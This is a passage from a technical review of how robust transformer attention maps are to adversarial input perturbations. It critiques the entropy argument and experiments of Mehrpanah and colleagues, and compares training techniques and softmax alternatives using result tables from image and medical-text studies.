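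1. Let S(E) be the set of all attention maps with entropy of at least E, and let M(E) be the greatest distance between any two of them.
2. The original map and the attacked map both belong to S(Entₘᵢₙ), so R(A) ≤ M(Entₘᵢₙ).
3. Raising the floor removes maps from the set and adds none, so M cannot increase.
4. If the floor reaches the maximum entropy, only the uniform map remains and M is zero.

In the two-token example, suppose inputs can only produce margins between −1 and 1. At σ = 1, the weight on the first token lies between 0.27 and 0.73, so entropy can't fall below 0.58 and no two maps are more than 0.65 apart. At σ = 20, entropy can fall almost to zero and two maps can be nearly 1.41 apart.

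The argument is sound for R as the proposition defines it, but that definition lets the attacker pick any map above the entropy floor, with no limit on how much the input may change. In the experiments, R is the largest change that an input perturbation within a fixed radius can cause. The proof gives only an upper bound on that quantity, and the bound can rise while the quantity falls. For the margin that moves from 0.9 to 0.7, increasing σ from 1 to 20 raises the bound from 0.65 to 1.41, while the actual change drops from 0.06 to about a millionth.

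Mehrpanah and colleagues conclude in a corollary that lower curvature does not generally improve the robustness of normalised attention "beyond this entropy-imposed bound". But the bound is an upper limit on how far a map can move, and a network can stay well below it. To show that a technique can't help, they would need a lower bound on the change that some small edit must cause in any softmax network, which Proposition 2 doesn't provide.

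The experiments also scale maps to unit length, which the proposition does not. This makes a big difference for very flat maps. Suppose that, over 196 patches, half have a weight 20% above average and half 20% below, and an attack swaps the two halves. The distance between the original and attacked maps is 0.03 unscaled but 0.39 at unit length, even though both maps have 99.6% of the maximum entropy. The proof works for either distance, but a small unscaled change doesn't imply a small R in the experiments.

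### From the learning rate to entropy

Proposition 2 has no learning rate in it. Mehrpanah and colleagues make the connection using a theorem by Zhai, Likhomanenko and colleagues (2023), in *Stabilizing Transformer Training by Preventing Attention Entropy Collapse*. For T tokens, let κ be the spectral norm of W_K W_Qᵀ (the most it can stretch a vector) multiplied by the spectral norm of XXᵀ, where the rows of X are the token vectors. Every row of attention weights then has an entropy of at least

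ln(1 + (T − 1)β) + κ√(T(T − 1)) β / (1 + (T − 1)β), with β = exp(−κ√(T/(T − 1)))

The bound is the entropy of the most concentrated attention weights that scores of limited size can produce. These weights arise when one token has a high score and all the others share the same low one. Some inputs and model weights reach this minimum exactly, so no tighter general bound exists. With 197 tokens, the minimum entropy is 5.28 at κ = 1, 3.67 at κ = 5, 0.09 at κ = 10 and 0.000008 at κ = 20.

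In the proposed chain, a higher learning rate produces larger query and key matrices, these lower the entropy floor, and a lower floor allows larger changes in the map. Good evidence supports the early part of the chain. When Zhai and colleagues doubled the default learning rate of a well-tuned image transformer, the entropy of all its attention layers collapsed to near zero and training diverged. *Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities* (2023) reproduced the growth of attention scores in small models by raising the learning rate. Normalising the queries and keys prevented the instability, which suggests that the size of the scores was the cause. The paper attributes the growth to the fact that scores depend on the product of the query and key weights.

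This evidence doesn't apply directly to ICR, because Zhai and colleagues explain the rapid growth of weight matrices by analysing Adam, an adaptive optimiser, whereas ICR relies on SGD. However, Mehrpanah and colleagues measured entropy in their own SGD-trained ViT-B/16. At a learning rate of 0.001, the average entropy was 5.3 in every layer they show, which matches uniform attention after rounding. At 0.45, it was between about 4.0 and 4.9. An entropy of 4.0 is equivalent to spreading attention evenly over about 55 of the 197 tokens.

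With the ICR settings, average entropy was between 5.0 and 5.3. ECR gave almost the same values at the low baseline learning rate, so a high learning rate isn't the only thing that lowers entropy. Both models are far from collapse on average, although some heads or tokens could still have very concentrated attention.

The theoretical entropy floor is much lower than these measurements. Each token vector in ViT-B/16 has 768 entries, which standard layer normalisation rescales to a variance of about one. The vector's squared length is then about 768, and the spectral norm of XXᵀ is at least that large. Attention divides its scores by √64 = 8, which reduces 768 to 96. If W_K W_Qᵀ has a spectral norm of only 0.3, κ is about 29 and the floor is around 2 × 10⁻⁹. Raising the learning rate can lower the floor further, but the greatest distance between two permitted maps stays at almost exactly √2.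 So the entropy floor is very unlikely to explain a difference in robustness between the baseline and ICR.

The size of the score response is a more plausible explanation. When attention is nearly uniform, most rows resemble the nearly tied pair of tokens, so larger query and key matrices make the map respond more strongly. Emadi's measurements suggest that this effect continues well after attention begins to sharpen. He trained three language models of 774 million parameters for 2,000 steps each and computed a lower bound on θ for a sample of rows from three layers.

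Average entropy fell from 98.7% of its maximum to 72.6%, and the average largest weight in a row rose from 0.010 to 0.174. But the median lower bound on θ stayed at 0.995 or above in every sampled layer. So for at least half of the rows, softmax remained about as sensitive to its scores as it can be, and saturation did not offset the larger matrices. A minority of rows did saturate. In the middle layer, the fifth percentile of the bound fell to between 0.26 and 0.58, and the largest weights in those rows approached 0.9.

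These results come from language models early in training, and could differ late in training or in image transformers. They still support the direction of the effect that Mehrpanah and colleagues predict, but for a different reason from the one in their proof. Raising the learning rate may well make softmax attention maps less robust by enlarging the scores. This argument doesn't extend to models where one token usually scores far higher than the rest.

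### Entropy collapse and flatness

An experiment by Zhai and colleagues complicates the idea that training near the edge of stability gives both flat minima and low attention entropy. They trained a ViT-B/16 on ImageNet and abruptly divided its softmax temperature by ten, which multiplies every attention score by ten. When they did this at epoch 10, during learning-rate warmup, entropy in the first attention layer dropped to near zero. The largest curvature with respect to the weights then exceeded the limit for stable training, about 38/η for their optimiser at learning rate η, and training became unstable.

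The same temperature change at epoch 50 had a smaller effect on entropy. Curvature stayed below the limit and the model recovered, although it ended up less accurate than a model trained without the change. Because the experiment changed the temperature directly, it is evidence that very concentrated attention can cause high curvature, not just occur alongside it. ICR depends on keeping curvature low, so a model that trains successfully with ICR has probably avoided a full entropy collapse, though its entropy can still fall to a limited extent.

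Mehrpanah and colleagues also describe normalisation itself as the obstacle. In their intuitive explanation, a higher learning rate changes the scale of the queries and keys, but the normalising term scales with them and cancels the effect. Softmax cancels a constant added to every score, but not a factor that multiplies them, as the two tables above show. The explanation also conflicts with their entropy argument, which depends on larger queries and keys making attention more concentrated.

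Proposition 2 does not apply to unnormalised kernelized attention, because its weights need not sum to one. Losing the proposition's upper bound on how far the map can move is no reason to expect the map to move less. The unnormalised map is still an intermediate value with its own first derivative, so the mismatch with output curvature remains. Mehrpanah and colleagues call removing normalisation necessary but not sufficient for robustness, and they report that the result depends on the activation function. The theory doesn't establish that removing normalisation is necessary, since softmax maps can be stable when one token's score is well above the others.

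### Limits on how fast attention can change

Other work bounds the Lipschitz constant of attention, the largest ratio between a change in a layer's output and the change in its input. In *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*, Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020) prove that standard attention has no such constant if its inputs can be arbitrarily large.

The proof sets one token to zero. All of that token's scores are then zero, so it attends equally to every token, whatever the others contain. For example, suppose the three tokens are the numbers 0, −t and t, and the query and key weights are 1. The first token then changes from 0 to 0.1.

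| t | Weights before | Weights after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.33, 0.30, 0.37 |
| 10 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.25, 0.09, 0.66 |

The larger t is, the faster the weights change, with no upper limit. The row starts at maximum entropy in both cases, so a uniform attention map can be unstable, and measuring a map's entropy can't replace perturbing its input. This is consistent with Proposition 2, which concerns the lowest entropy a layer can reach, not the entropy of the current map.

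Attention has a finite Lipschitz constant when the size of its inputs is bounded, as it is in real transformers, mainly through layer normalisation. For n tokens of bounded size, Castin, Ablin and Peyré (2023) prove in *How Smooth Is Attention?* an upper bound on this constant that grows with √n. On real text in BERT and GPT-2, they measured growth closer to n^(1/4), though it reached √n on inputs they constructed adversarially. If a text becomes 16 times longer, the bound quadruples, but the constant measured on real text only about doubles. The constant seems to grow much more slowly on typical inputs than in the worst case, which is one more reason not to read an upper bound as a prediction.

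The dependence on length comes partly from how one measures change. Emadi measures only the largest change in any token, instead of adding up the changes over all tokens, and his bound has no length factor. He keeps θ in his local bound, so the bound depends on how the attention weights are distributed. Yudin, Gaponov and colleagues (2025) also derive a local bound that depends on this distribution, in *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution*.

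These bounds are more informative than a single worst case for all inputs, but they apply to the layer's output. The output can stay the same while the attention weights change a great deal, as when c₁ = c₂. It can also change because of the value vectors while the weights stay fixed. A small Lipschitz constant for the network therefore does not guarantee stable attention maps. Guaranteeing them would require a bound on the derivative of the weights themselves, through the scores and all the earlier layers.

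### Temperature as the counterpart of softplus smoothing

Softmax has a counterpart to the sharpness β of softplus, a temperature τ that divides every score:

a = softmax(z / τ)

The correspondence is exact for two tokens. The weight on the first token is sigmoid(σm/τ), and the slope of softplus is sigmoid(βx), so σ/τ corresponds to β. Raising the temperature therefore smooths the switch from one token to the other.

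Gao and Pavel (2017) prove in *On the Properties of the Softmax Function* that, at temperature τ, the weights can change by at most 1/τ times as much as the scores. Nair's result tightens this bound to 1/(2τ). With σ = 20 and τ = 20, the nearly tied tokens behave as they did at σ = 1, and the change in the map falls from 1.08 to 0.07.

But a higher temperature also makes the map less informative. At a temperature of 20, the nearly tied pair gets weights of 0.52 and 0.48, from which a reader learns almost nothing. The weights of the pair with a clear leader go from about 1.00 and 0.00 to 0.71 and 0.29. Mehrpanah and colleagues object to temperature scaling because a very high temperature makes every map nearly uniform. They add that people usually apply it after training, which changes the model and can reduce both its accuracy and the faithfulness of its maps.

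One could leave the model unchanged and use the higher temperature only to draw the map, much as Dombrowski and colleagues did with softplus. The predictions would stay the same, but the map would show weights that the model never used.

Training with a higher temperature avoids this mismatch but has other problems. When Zhai and colleagues raised the temperature to 100 at epoch 10, entropy rose as expected and performance dropped, although the model later recovered. A model can also undo a fixed temperature by learning larger query and key matrices, because only the ratio σ/τ affects the attention weights. *Eureka-Moments in Transformers* notes that the right temperature is hard to choose and strongly affects what the model learns.

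Raising the temperature can make an attention map less stable. If one token's score is far above the others, the softmax is saturated and hardly responds to small changes. A higher temperature reduces the saturation, so the softmax responds more. In the film-review example, the row with scores multiplied by 4 has a largest change of 0.29. A temperature of 2 halves those scores, which gives the row multiplied by 2, where the largest change is 0.92.

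Temperature also does not change the ranking of tokens within a row, because dividing every score by the same positive number keeps them in the same order. Applying a temperature to one head's map therefore leaves Spearman's ρ, Kendall's τ and top-k overlap unchanged. When an edit moves the margin from 0.1 to −0.1, the two tokens swap places at every temperature. A high temperature reduces the measured distance to almost zero, but a reader looking for the token with the most attention still finds a different one after the edit.

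## The gradient techniques tested on attention maps

In the main direct test of transfer, adversarial training made softmax attention maps slightly more robust, while most other techniques had little effect or made the maps less robust. Mehrpanah and colleagues, who presented the test at the machine learning conference ICML 2026, conclude that techniques built for gradient maps often don't transfer to softmax attention. An earlier experiment on medical text found larger benefits, but the two studies mostly agree on adversarial training.

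Mehrpanah and colleagues trained image transformers from scratch, using ViT-B/16 on Imagenette and the smaller ViT-Tiny on STL-10 (eight layers) and CIFAR-10 (six layers). For each model, they trained an untreated baseline and versions with smooth activations, ECR, adversarial training, SAM and ICR. They stopped training when the loss reached a set threshold, to compare networks that fit their training data about equally well. They then searched for the input change that changed each attention map the most and averaged the sensitivity R over 500 images.

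They did this for raw attention from the last layer, the mean over layers, rollout, flow, and the gradient-weighted attention of Chefer and colleagues. The search took 50 steps of size 0.05, enough to reach the edge of the permitted region. The search against gradient maps was shorter and could not reach the edge. The baseline ViT-B/16 has an R of 0.14 for raw attention and 0.11 for the plain gradient map, but we can't tell from these values which map is more robust.

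### Imagenette with softmax attention

| Training | Raw | Mean | Rollout | Flow | Gradient-weighted | Average entropy | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.14 | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.19 | 0.03 | 5.26 | 67% |
| Smooth activation, before training | 0.13 | 0.03 | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.02 | 5.27 | 63% |
| Smooth activation, after training | 0.12 | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.03 | 5.27 | 59% |
| ECR | 0.23 | 0.12 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.03 | 5.02 | 74% |
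| Adversarial training | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.03 | 5.27 | 68% |
| SAM | 0.13 | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.03 | 5.27 | 66% |
| ICR | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.04 | 5.03 | 73% |

*Sensitivity R of attention maps under softmax, from Mehrpanah and colleagues. Lower R is more robust. The maximum entropy is 5.27 after rounding down.*

Adversarial training lowered R for four of the five maps and left the fifth unchanged. The improvement is modest, though the choice of images is unlikely to explain it, because the standard error of each 500-image average is only about 0.003. But the significance tests compare images, not training runs, so they don't show how much R would change after retraining the same network from a different random start.

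ECR and ICR made rollout maps two and a half to three times as sensitive and flow maps twice as sensitive. These techniques had given the best combination of accuracy and stable gradient maps, so their results are the strongest evidence that robustness techniques don't carry over to attention maps. Mehrpanah and colleagues attribute the difference to entropy. The networks with the lowest entropy, at 5.02 and 5.03, have by far the most sensitive mean, rollout and flow maps.

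But the ECR and ICR networks are also the most accurate, at 74% and 73%, and no other network exceeds 68%. The baseline gets a third of the images wrong in a ten-class task, and its attention is almost uniform, so it may have learned little about where to attend. ECR and ICR could have produced more sensitive maps because their networks learned to attend more selectively, giving the attack a pattern to disrupt. Matching the networks by training loss didn't remove this difference.

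R also tends to be small when a map's pattern is faint. In the kind of map described earlier, half of the 196 patches are above average and half are below by the same amount. This deviation is about 19% at an entropy of 5.26 and about 67% at an entropy of 5.03. If an attack replaces the pattern with an unrelated one of equal strength, R is 0.26 for the 19% deviation and 0.79 for the 67% deviation.

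That is a threefold difference, close to the measured rise in rollout from 0.12 to 0.35, so rollout may lose a similar share of its pattern in both networks. The comparison is rough because the entropies in the table are averages over layers and don't describe the rollout map. For raw attention, R stayed at 0.14 with ICR even though average entropy fell, which could mean that the map became more stable relative to the strength of its pattern.

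The example heatmaps are consistent with this. In the baseline's last layer, the original maps are faint, and after the attack the attention collapses onto a single patch. With ICR, the maps are clearer and change less. If the baseline's collapse is real, that example can't be typical, because moving from a uniform map to a single patch would give an R of 1.36, while the baseline's R averages 0.14 with a standard deviation of 0.06.

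The results table also has a "ViT-Tiny" label beside the softmax results, although the caption and the list of training settings give the model as ViT-B/16. The label is probably left over from the tables for the smaller datasets, which have the same layout. If it is right, however, the table compares softmax and kernelized attention in networks of different sizes.

A separate plot of ViT-B/16's entropy doesn't resolve the question. The 11 layers it shows average about 5.22 with ICR, but the table gives 5.03. Both numbers could describe the same 12-layer network only if the remaining layer had an entropy of about 3.

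### CIFAR-10 and STL-10 with softmax attention

ICR looks much better on CIFAR-10, where it reduced the sensitivity of raw attention from 0.91 to 0.00. It also made the mean map and gradient-weighted attention more robust.

| Training | Raw | Mean | Rollout | Flow | Gradient-weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.91 | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 1.01 |
| Smooth activation, before training | 0.99 | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.79 | 1.06 |
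| Smooth activation, after training | 0.86 | 0.53 | 0.70 | 0.78 | 1.08 |
| ECR | 0.01 | 0.44 | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.99 |
| Adversarial training | 0.96 | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| SAM | 0.00 | 0.32 | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| ICR | 0.00 | 0.34 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.85 |

*Sensitivity R on CIFAR-10 under softmax, from Mehrpanah and colleagues.*

These results contradict any general claim that gradient techniques can't stabilise softmax attention. But a sensitivity of zero is suspicious. The last layer may produce nearly the same map for every image, which would make the map stable but useless as an explanation. Or the attack may have failed because it follows the map's derivative, which could be close to zero at the original image even if the map changes further away. The improvement also didn't extend to rollout, which went from 0.70 to 0.77, or to flow, which stayed at 0.80.

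The learning rate alone doesn't explain the zeros. ICR used a rate of 0.3 for the body of the network, SAM used the baseline's 0.05, and ECR used 0.001. ECR's result is hard to interpret because both the penalty and the learning rate differ from the baseline.

On STL-10, ICR made every map slightly less robust.

| Training | Raw | Mean | Rollout | Flow | Gradient-weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
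| Baseline | 0.23 | 0.15 | 0.41 | 0.45 | 0.44 |
| Smooth activation, before training | 0.28 | 0.17 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| Smooth activation, after training | 0.19 | 0.13 | 0.41 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| ECR | 0.29 | 0.16 | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.37 |
| Adversarial training | 0.21 | 0.12 | 0.35 | 0.38 | 0.37 |
| SAM | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.51 |
| ICR | 0.31 | 0.17 | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.47 |

*Sensitivity R on STL-10 under softmax, from Mehrpanah and colleagues.*

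This is a weak test of ICR. It only doubled the learning rate of the network's body, from 0.05 to 0.1, and lowered the classifier's from 0.05 to 0.01, while on Imagenette the body's rate rose a hundredfold. Mehrpanah and colleagues also say that their transformers don't converge reliably on such a small dataset, which makes the sensitivity of attention maps unpredictable.

Five maps and three datasets give 15 comparisons with the baseline for each technique. Adversarial training improved robustness most consistently overall, and it was the only technique that made all five maps more robust on STL-10.

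| Technique | Lower R | Same R | Higher R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 12 | 1 | 2 |
| Smooth activation, after training | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| Smooth activation, before training | 6 | 1 | 8 |
| SAM | 6 | 3 | 6 |
| ECR | 5 | 1 | 9 |
| ICR | 3 | 2 | 10 |

*Number of map and dataset combinations in which each technique changed R under softmax, counted from the rounded results.*

Many of these differences are only 0.01 or 0.02, and the five maps from one network aren't independent, so the counts aren't a significance test. They still don't fit a rule that gradient techniques fail on attention maps, because ICR mostly failed but adversarial training mostly gave small improvements.

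Adversarial training and ECR both act on the output's first derivative, which depends partly on how fast the attention weights change. Their results may differ because the adversarial training was weaker. Adversarial training on Imagenette altered the standardised inputs by only 0.001 and left accuracy and entropy almost unchanged, while ECR changed both considerably. The results include only one strength of adversarial training per dataset, so it's unclear whether a stronger version would help more or start to behave like ECR.

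### Does entropy predict sensitivity?

Mehrpanah and colleagues treat the Imagenette results as support for Proposition 2, which says that a higher minimum entropy limits how far an attention map can move. But the tables report average entropy on ordinary images. A network's average entropy can be near the maximum even if an attacker can find an image that concentrates the network's attention on one patch.

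A plot that covers 500 images at each learning rate, layer by layer, gives better evidence. In it, maps further from uniform tend to be more sensitive. But the learning rate also changes the size of the queries and keys and how well the network has learned its task, so the plot doesn't show that entropy is the cause.

On CIFAR-10, average entropy has no such relationship with the sensitivity of raw attention. All seven networks have an average entropy within 0.0001 of the maximum, ln 64 ≈ 4.1589, yet their raw sensitivities range from 0.00 to 0.99. SAM and ICR have the lowest entropies, by a tiny margin, and also the lowest sensitivities, which is the opposite of what the entropy explanation predicts.

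Their entropy calculation may have hidden real differences. Unnormalised attention weights don't form a probability distribution, so for the two smaller datasets they applied a softmax to the weights before calculating entropy. If they also did this for the softmax networks, those weights went through softmax twice. The row 0.09, 0.24, 0.67 from the film-review example would become 0.25, 0.30, 0.45, and its entropy would rise from 0.83 to 1.07, almost the maximum of 1.10.

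The effect is stronger with more tokens. If one of 64 tokens has all the attention, a second softmax raises the entropy from 0 to 4.144, so the entropy of any row would be between 4.144 and 4.159. This would explain why all seven networks look nearly uniform. It is unclear from the captions whether the extra softmax was applied to every network or only to the unnormalised ones.

### Replacing softmax with unnormalised kernelized attention

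To test whether normalisation prevents transfer, Mehrpanah and colleagues replaced softmax with

A = φ(Q)φ(K)ᵀ

where φ is a function that acts on each entry of the queries and keys separately. Each token's output is still the sum of the value vectors multiplied by its row of A, but nothing makes the row sum to one. In their main version, φ is GELU, which multiplies x by the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. It gives 0.84 at x = 1, 0 at x = 0 and −0.16 at x = −1.

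In the film-review example, the query for "drags" was (1, 1, 1, 1), and the keys were (1, −1, 0, 0) for "the", (1, 1, 0, 0) for "plot" and (1, 1, 1, 1) for "drags". Applying GELU to each entry of the query and keys, then taking dot products, gives weights of 0.57, 1.42 and 2.83. If the key for "plot" becomes (1, 1, 1, 0), its weight rises to 2.12 and the other two stay the same. With softmax, the same change lowered the weights of both other tokens. GELU weights can also be negative, so a reader can't treat them as shares of attention.

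| Training | Raw | Mean | Rollout | Flow | Gradient-weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.47 | 0.09 | 0.29 | 0.17 | 0.73 |
| ECR | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.85 | 0.24 | 0.88 |
| Adversarial training | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.62 |
| SAM | 0.50 | 0.08 | 0.27 | 0.19 | 0.69 |
| ICR | 0.33 | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 1.01 |

*Sensitivity R on Imagenette with unnormalised kernelized attention and GELU, from Mehrpanah and colleagues.*

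With softmax removed, ICR made raw attention, rollout and flow more robust. It made no difference to the mean map, and it made gradient-weighted attention less robust, raising R from 0.73 to 1.01. Adversarial training did better than ICR on three maps and worse only on rollout. Removing softmax therefore seems to let ICR help with some maps, but ICR isn't the best technique for most of them.

Switching to kernelized attention also made most maps more sensitive before ICR was applied. Even after ICR, raw attention has an R of 0.33, more than twice the 0.14 of the untreated softmax network. Rollout is also higher (0.17 compared with 0.12), and only flow is lower (0.15 compared with 0.19). The kernelized network uses GELU rather than the softmax baseline's ReLU in its feed-forward layers, but this explains little of the gap, because the softmax network with GELU scored 0.13 for raw attention.

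Gradient-weighted attention worsened the most, from 0.03 in the softmax baseline to 0.73 in the kernelized one. Many image methods are built on gradient-weighted attention, and anyone who relies on them would have a strong reason to keep softmax.

Kernelized attention compares more favourably if both networks use ICR. Rollout then has an R of 0.17 instead of 0.35, and flow 0.15 instead of 0.40. Mehrpanah and colleagues report comparable accuracy for the two kinds of attention on Imagenette and CIFAR-10. Kernelized attention with ICR could therefore suit someone who uses rollout or flow and wants the accuracy of a high learning rate. They would have to train the network from scratch, since replacing the attention mechanism makes pretrained weights unusable.

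### What removing normalisation can change

For a map taken from one row of one head, softmax's normalisation has no direct effect on R. Softmax divides the exponential of each score by the sum of the row's exponentials, but R is calculated after scaling the map to unit length, which cancels that sum.

Normalisation makes little difference to R in the film-review example. When the key for "plot" changes, R is 0.19 for the softmax row and 0.18 for the GELU row, even though softmax lowers the other two weights and GELU doesn't.

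Normalisation can still matter when a map combines several heads or layers, because it determines how much each row contributes. It can also change what the network learns. Mehrpanah and colleagues report that normalised versions of kernelised attention behave much like softmax as the learning rate rises, which suggests that normalisation does affect training. But they omit the plots for those versions because the trends are so similar.

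Rollout averages each attention matrix with the identity, which gives the residual connection half of the total only if the attention row sums to one. The GELU row in the example sums to 4.82, so the residual connection would get 17%. Unless the rows are rescaled first, neither rollout nor its sensitivity means the same thing in the two kinds of network.

### Results on the smaller datasets

On CIFAR-10, ICR improved four of the five kernelized maps. For example, it lowered R from 0.52 to 0.25 for raw attention and from 0.85 to 0.74 for rollout. Accuracy also rose with the learning rate. But the network labelled ECR had a similar drop in R for raw attention, to 0.27, and a larger one for rollout, to 0.43.

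ECR's penalty in that experiment had a coefficient of 10⁻⁸, ten million times smaller than on Imagenette, so it probably had almost no effect. ECR's main difference from the baseline was a learning rate 20 times lower. ICR's rate was 3.5 times higher. If both a much lower and a higher rate stabilise the map, the improvement from ICR isn't good evidence that high learning rates help.

ICR did badly on STL-10, increasing rollout's sensitivity from 0.12 to 0.61 and that of gradient-weighted attention from 0.69 to 1.22. For raw attention, the baseline's average sensitivity was already only 0.04, but the standard deviation was 0.24. An average that low can still include a few complete failures, since a map that moved by 1.4 on 3% of images and not at all on the rest would have about the same mean and standard deviation.

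Across the three datasets, adversarial training lowered R in 13 of the 15 kernelized combinations, SAM in 10, and ICR and ECR in 8 each. ICR did better than it had with softmax, where it lowered R in only 3 cases, but adversarial training was again the most consistent technique.

### Only one activation function worked

The improvement from ICR also depends on the choice of φ. Mehrpanah and colleagues tried four alternatives to GELU on Imagenette, and with each, sensitivity increased as attention became less uniform, as it had with softmax.

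| φ | Value at −1 | Value at 0 | Value at 1 | Sensitivity as attention becomes less uniform |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GELU | −0.16 | 0 | 0.84 | Falls |
| ReLU | 0 | 0 | 1 | Rises |
| Softplus, β = 3 | 0.02 | 0.23 | 1.02 | Rises |
| ELU + 1 | 0.37 | 1 | 2 | Rises |
| Cosine similarity | – | – | – | Rises |

*Cosine similarity scales whole queries and keys to unit length, so it has no fixed value for a single entry.*

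Normalisation doesn't seem to be the only obstacle. If it were, removing it should have helped with other functions too. Among the functions in the table that act on a single entry, only GELU can be negative, but this doesn't seem to explain its result, because cosine similarity can also produce negative weights and behaved like softmax. Mehrpanah and colleagues suggest that each function makes the network favour patterns of a different complexity, but leave this for future work. They also can't explain why GELU and softplus, which have similar curves, gave opposite results.

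Because only GELU worked out of the five functions, its success could be partly due to chance. The CIFAR-10 results offer some support for the effect, but the STL-10 results mostly don't. Mehrpanah and colleagues write in their abstract that kernel-based attention "restores the robustness gains in transformer models", a stronger claim than their results justify. In the conclusions of their conference slides, they leave out attention and discuss only the effect of training on attribution in general.

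### A test on medical text

In *DARE*, Ivankay, Rigotti and Frossard (2023) tested two training techniques on pretrained language models with softmax attention. They fine-tuned RoBERTa on patients' drug reviews, BioLinkBERT on abstracts about cancer, and Clinical-Longformer on hospital discharge summaries averaging 2,500 words. Their attack replaced words with alternatives that were likely under a language model for the same field, and it had to leave the predicted labels unchanged.

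One technique was ordinary adversarial training, which trains the model on texts altered to increase its error. The other, FAR-IG, adapts an earlier method for images. It searches for edits that increase a combination of the model's error and the change in its Integrated Gradients map, then trains the model to reduce both. FAR-IG never uses the attention map during training, so any improvement in the attention map is a case of transfer.

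| Dataset and map | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | FAR-IG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer abstracts, attention | 0.66 | 0.74 | 0.86 |
| Cancer abstracts, Integrated Gradients | 0.06 | 0.46 | 0.65 |
| Drug reviews, attention | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| Drug reviews, Integrated Gradients | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Hospital summaries, attention | 0.70 | 0.76 | – |
| Hospital summaries, Integrated Gradients | 0.00 | 0.00 | – |

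*Cosine similarity between the maps before and after the attack, from Ivankay and colleagues. Higher is more robust.*

Both techniques made attention more robust on every dataset where Ivankay and colleagues report results. Similarities of 0.66, 0.74 and 0.86 correspond to distances of about 0.82, 0.72 and 0.53 on the scale of R. On the hospital summaries, adversarial training stabilised attention slightly but had no effect on Integrated Gradients, so a technique can help attention even where it doesn't help the gradient method.

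Another measure, k, is the ratio of the change in the map to the change in the text. FAR-IG reduced k for attention from 0.77 to 0.30 on the cancer abstracts and from 2.1 to 0.73 on the drug reviews. Adversarial training reduced it to 0.59 and 1.1, respectively. Because k accounts for the size of the edits, smaller edits by the attack don't fully explain the improvement.

FAR-IG has an advantage in this test because its training used the same attack as the evaluation. Ivankay and colleagues acknowledge that a stronger attack might still succeed. They don't report attention entropy, so flatter maps could account for part of the improvement, since cosine similarity rises as two positive maps become more uniform, even if their patterns differ.

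Their results are compatible with those of Mehrpanah and colleagues in one respect, which is that adversarial training gave small to moderate improvements both in pretrained text models and in small image models trained from scratch. FAR-IG has no counterpart in the image experiments, and nobody appears to have tested ICR on a pretrained transformer. Mehrpanah and colleagues suggest trying larger datasets, such as ImageNet, and pretrained models next. No independent replication of their attention experiments seems to have appeared yet.

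### Newer alternatives to softmax

Several recent papers replace softmax for other reasons, such as accuracy or stable training. Their results show how attention maps could change, but the papers don't test whether gradient techniques transfer.

*Sigmoid Self-Attention has Lower Sample Complexity than Softmax Self-Attention* (2025) defines sigmoid attention as applying the sigmoid function to each score separately. Scores of 0, 1 and 2 become weights of 0.50, 0.73 and 0.88. Raising the middle score to 1.5 raises its weight to 0.82 and does not change the others. Since the slope of the sigmoid is never more than 1/4, each weight changes by at most a quarter as much as its score. This limits how much the weights change before they are scaled to unit length, but the scores can still change a lot when the input changes slightly.

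*Better Models, Faster Training* (2026) compares sigmoid with softmax attention in models that learn from gene activity in single cells. The sigmoid models separated cell types better even when both kinds of model predicted hidden data equally well. The measured distance between the cardiac and endothelial cell groups was 0.53 with sigmoid and 0.41 with softmax. The paper suggests that sigmoid helps because a model can attend strongly to one gene without taking attention from others. These results concern what the models learn and don't show whether their attention maps are stable.

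Other variants keep a form of normalisation. Softmax-1 adds one to the denominator, so a head can give little weight to every token. In *Specialization of softmax attention heads* (2026), softmax-1 and a variant called B-softmax concentrated more on the one relevant token than standard softmax did. Like removing normalisation altogether, adding one to the denominator rescales each row without changing its direction, so softmax and softmax-1 have the same R at the same scores. Any difference in robustness would have to come from what the networks learn.

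*Softpick* (2025) uses a rectified version of softmax to remove attention sinks, tokens that attract a lot of attention regardless of their content. It visually compares attention maps from language models with 340 million and 1.8 billion parameters to those from softmax models, on three unaltered sample texts. A sink's large constant weight hides changes in attention to other tokens, so removing sinks could raise R even if attention to those tokens is no less stable.

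In the earlier example of a separator token with a constant weight of 0.90, R is 0.08 with the separator and 1.11 without it. A test comparing softpick with softmax would need to measure the same words in both models and leave out the sink.

Differential attention subtracts one softmax map from another to cancel the attention they share. *Understanding Sensitivity of Differential Attention through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness* (2025) finds that this subtraction can make a model more sensitive to small input changes when the gradients of the two maps point in opposite directions. For example, a token might have weights of 0.50 and 0.40 in the two maps, a difference of 0.10. If an input change raises the first weight by 0.02 and lowers the second by 0.02, neither weight changes by more than 5%, but the difference grows by 40%, to 0.14.

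The paper also finds that stacking more differential attention layers can reduce the effect of small perturbations, though the protection weakens under stronger attacks.

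## Methods that stabilise attention maps directly

Some methods work on attention directly instead of relying on a gradient technique to carry over. Attention AT alters the attention scores during training, SEAT trains a replacement for the attention weights, and Faithful Vision Transformers add noise to the image and average the resulting maps. None of them aims to reduce the curvature of the model's output with respect to its input. Averaging over noise has the clearest mathematical justification and some independent evidence, though it can make each explanation about ten times slower to compute. Attention AT and SEAT mainly train the model to keep its prediction stable when attention changes, which doesn't guarantee that attention stays stable when the input changes.

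### Adversarial training on the attention scores

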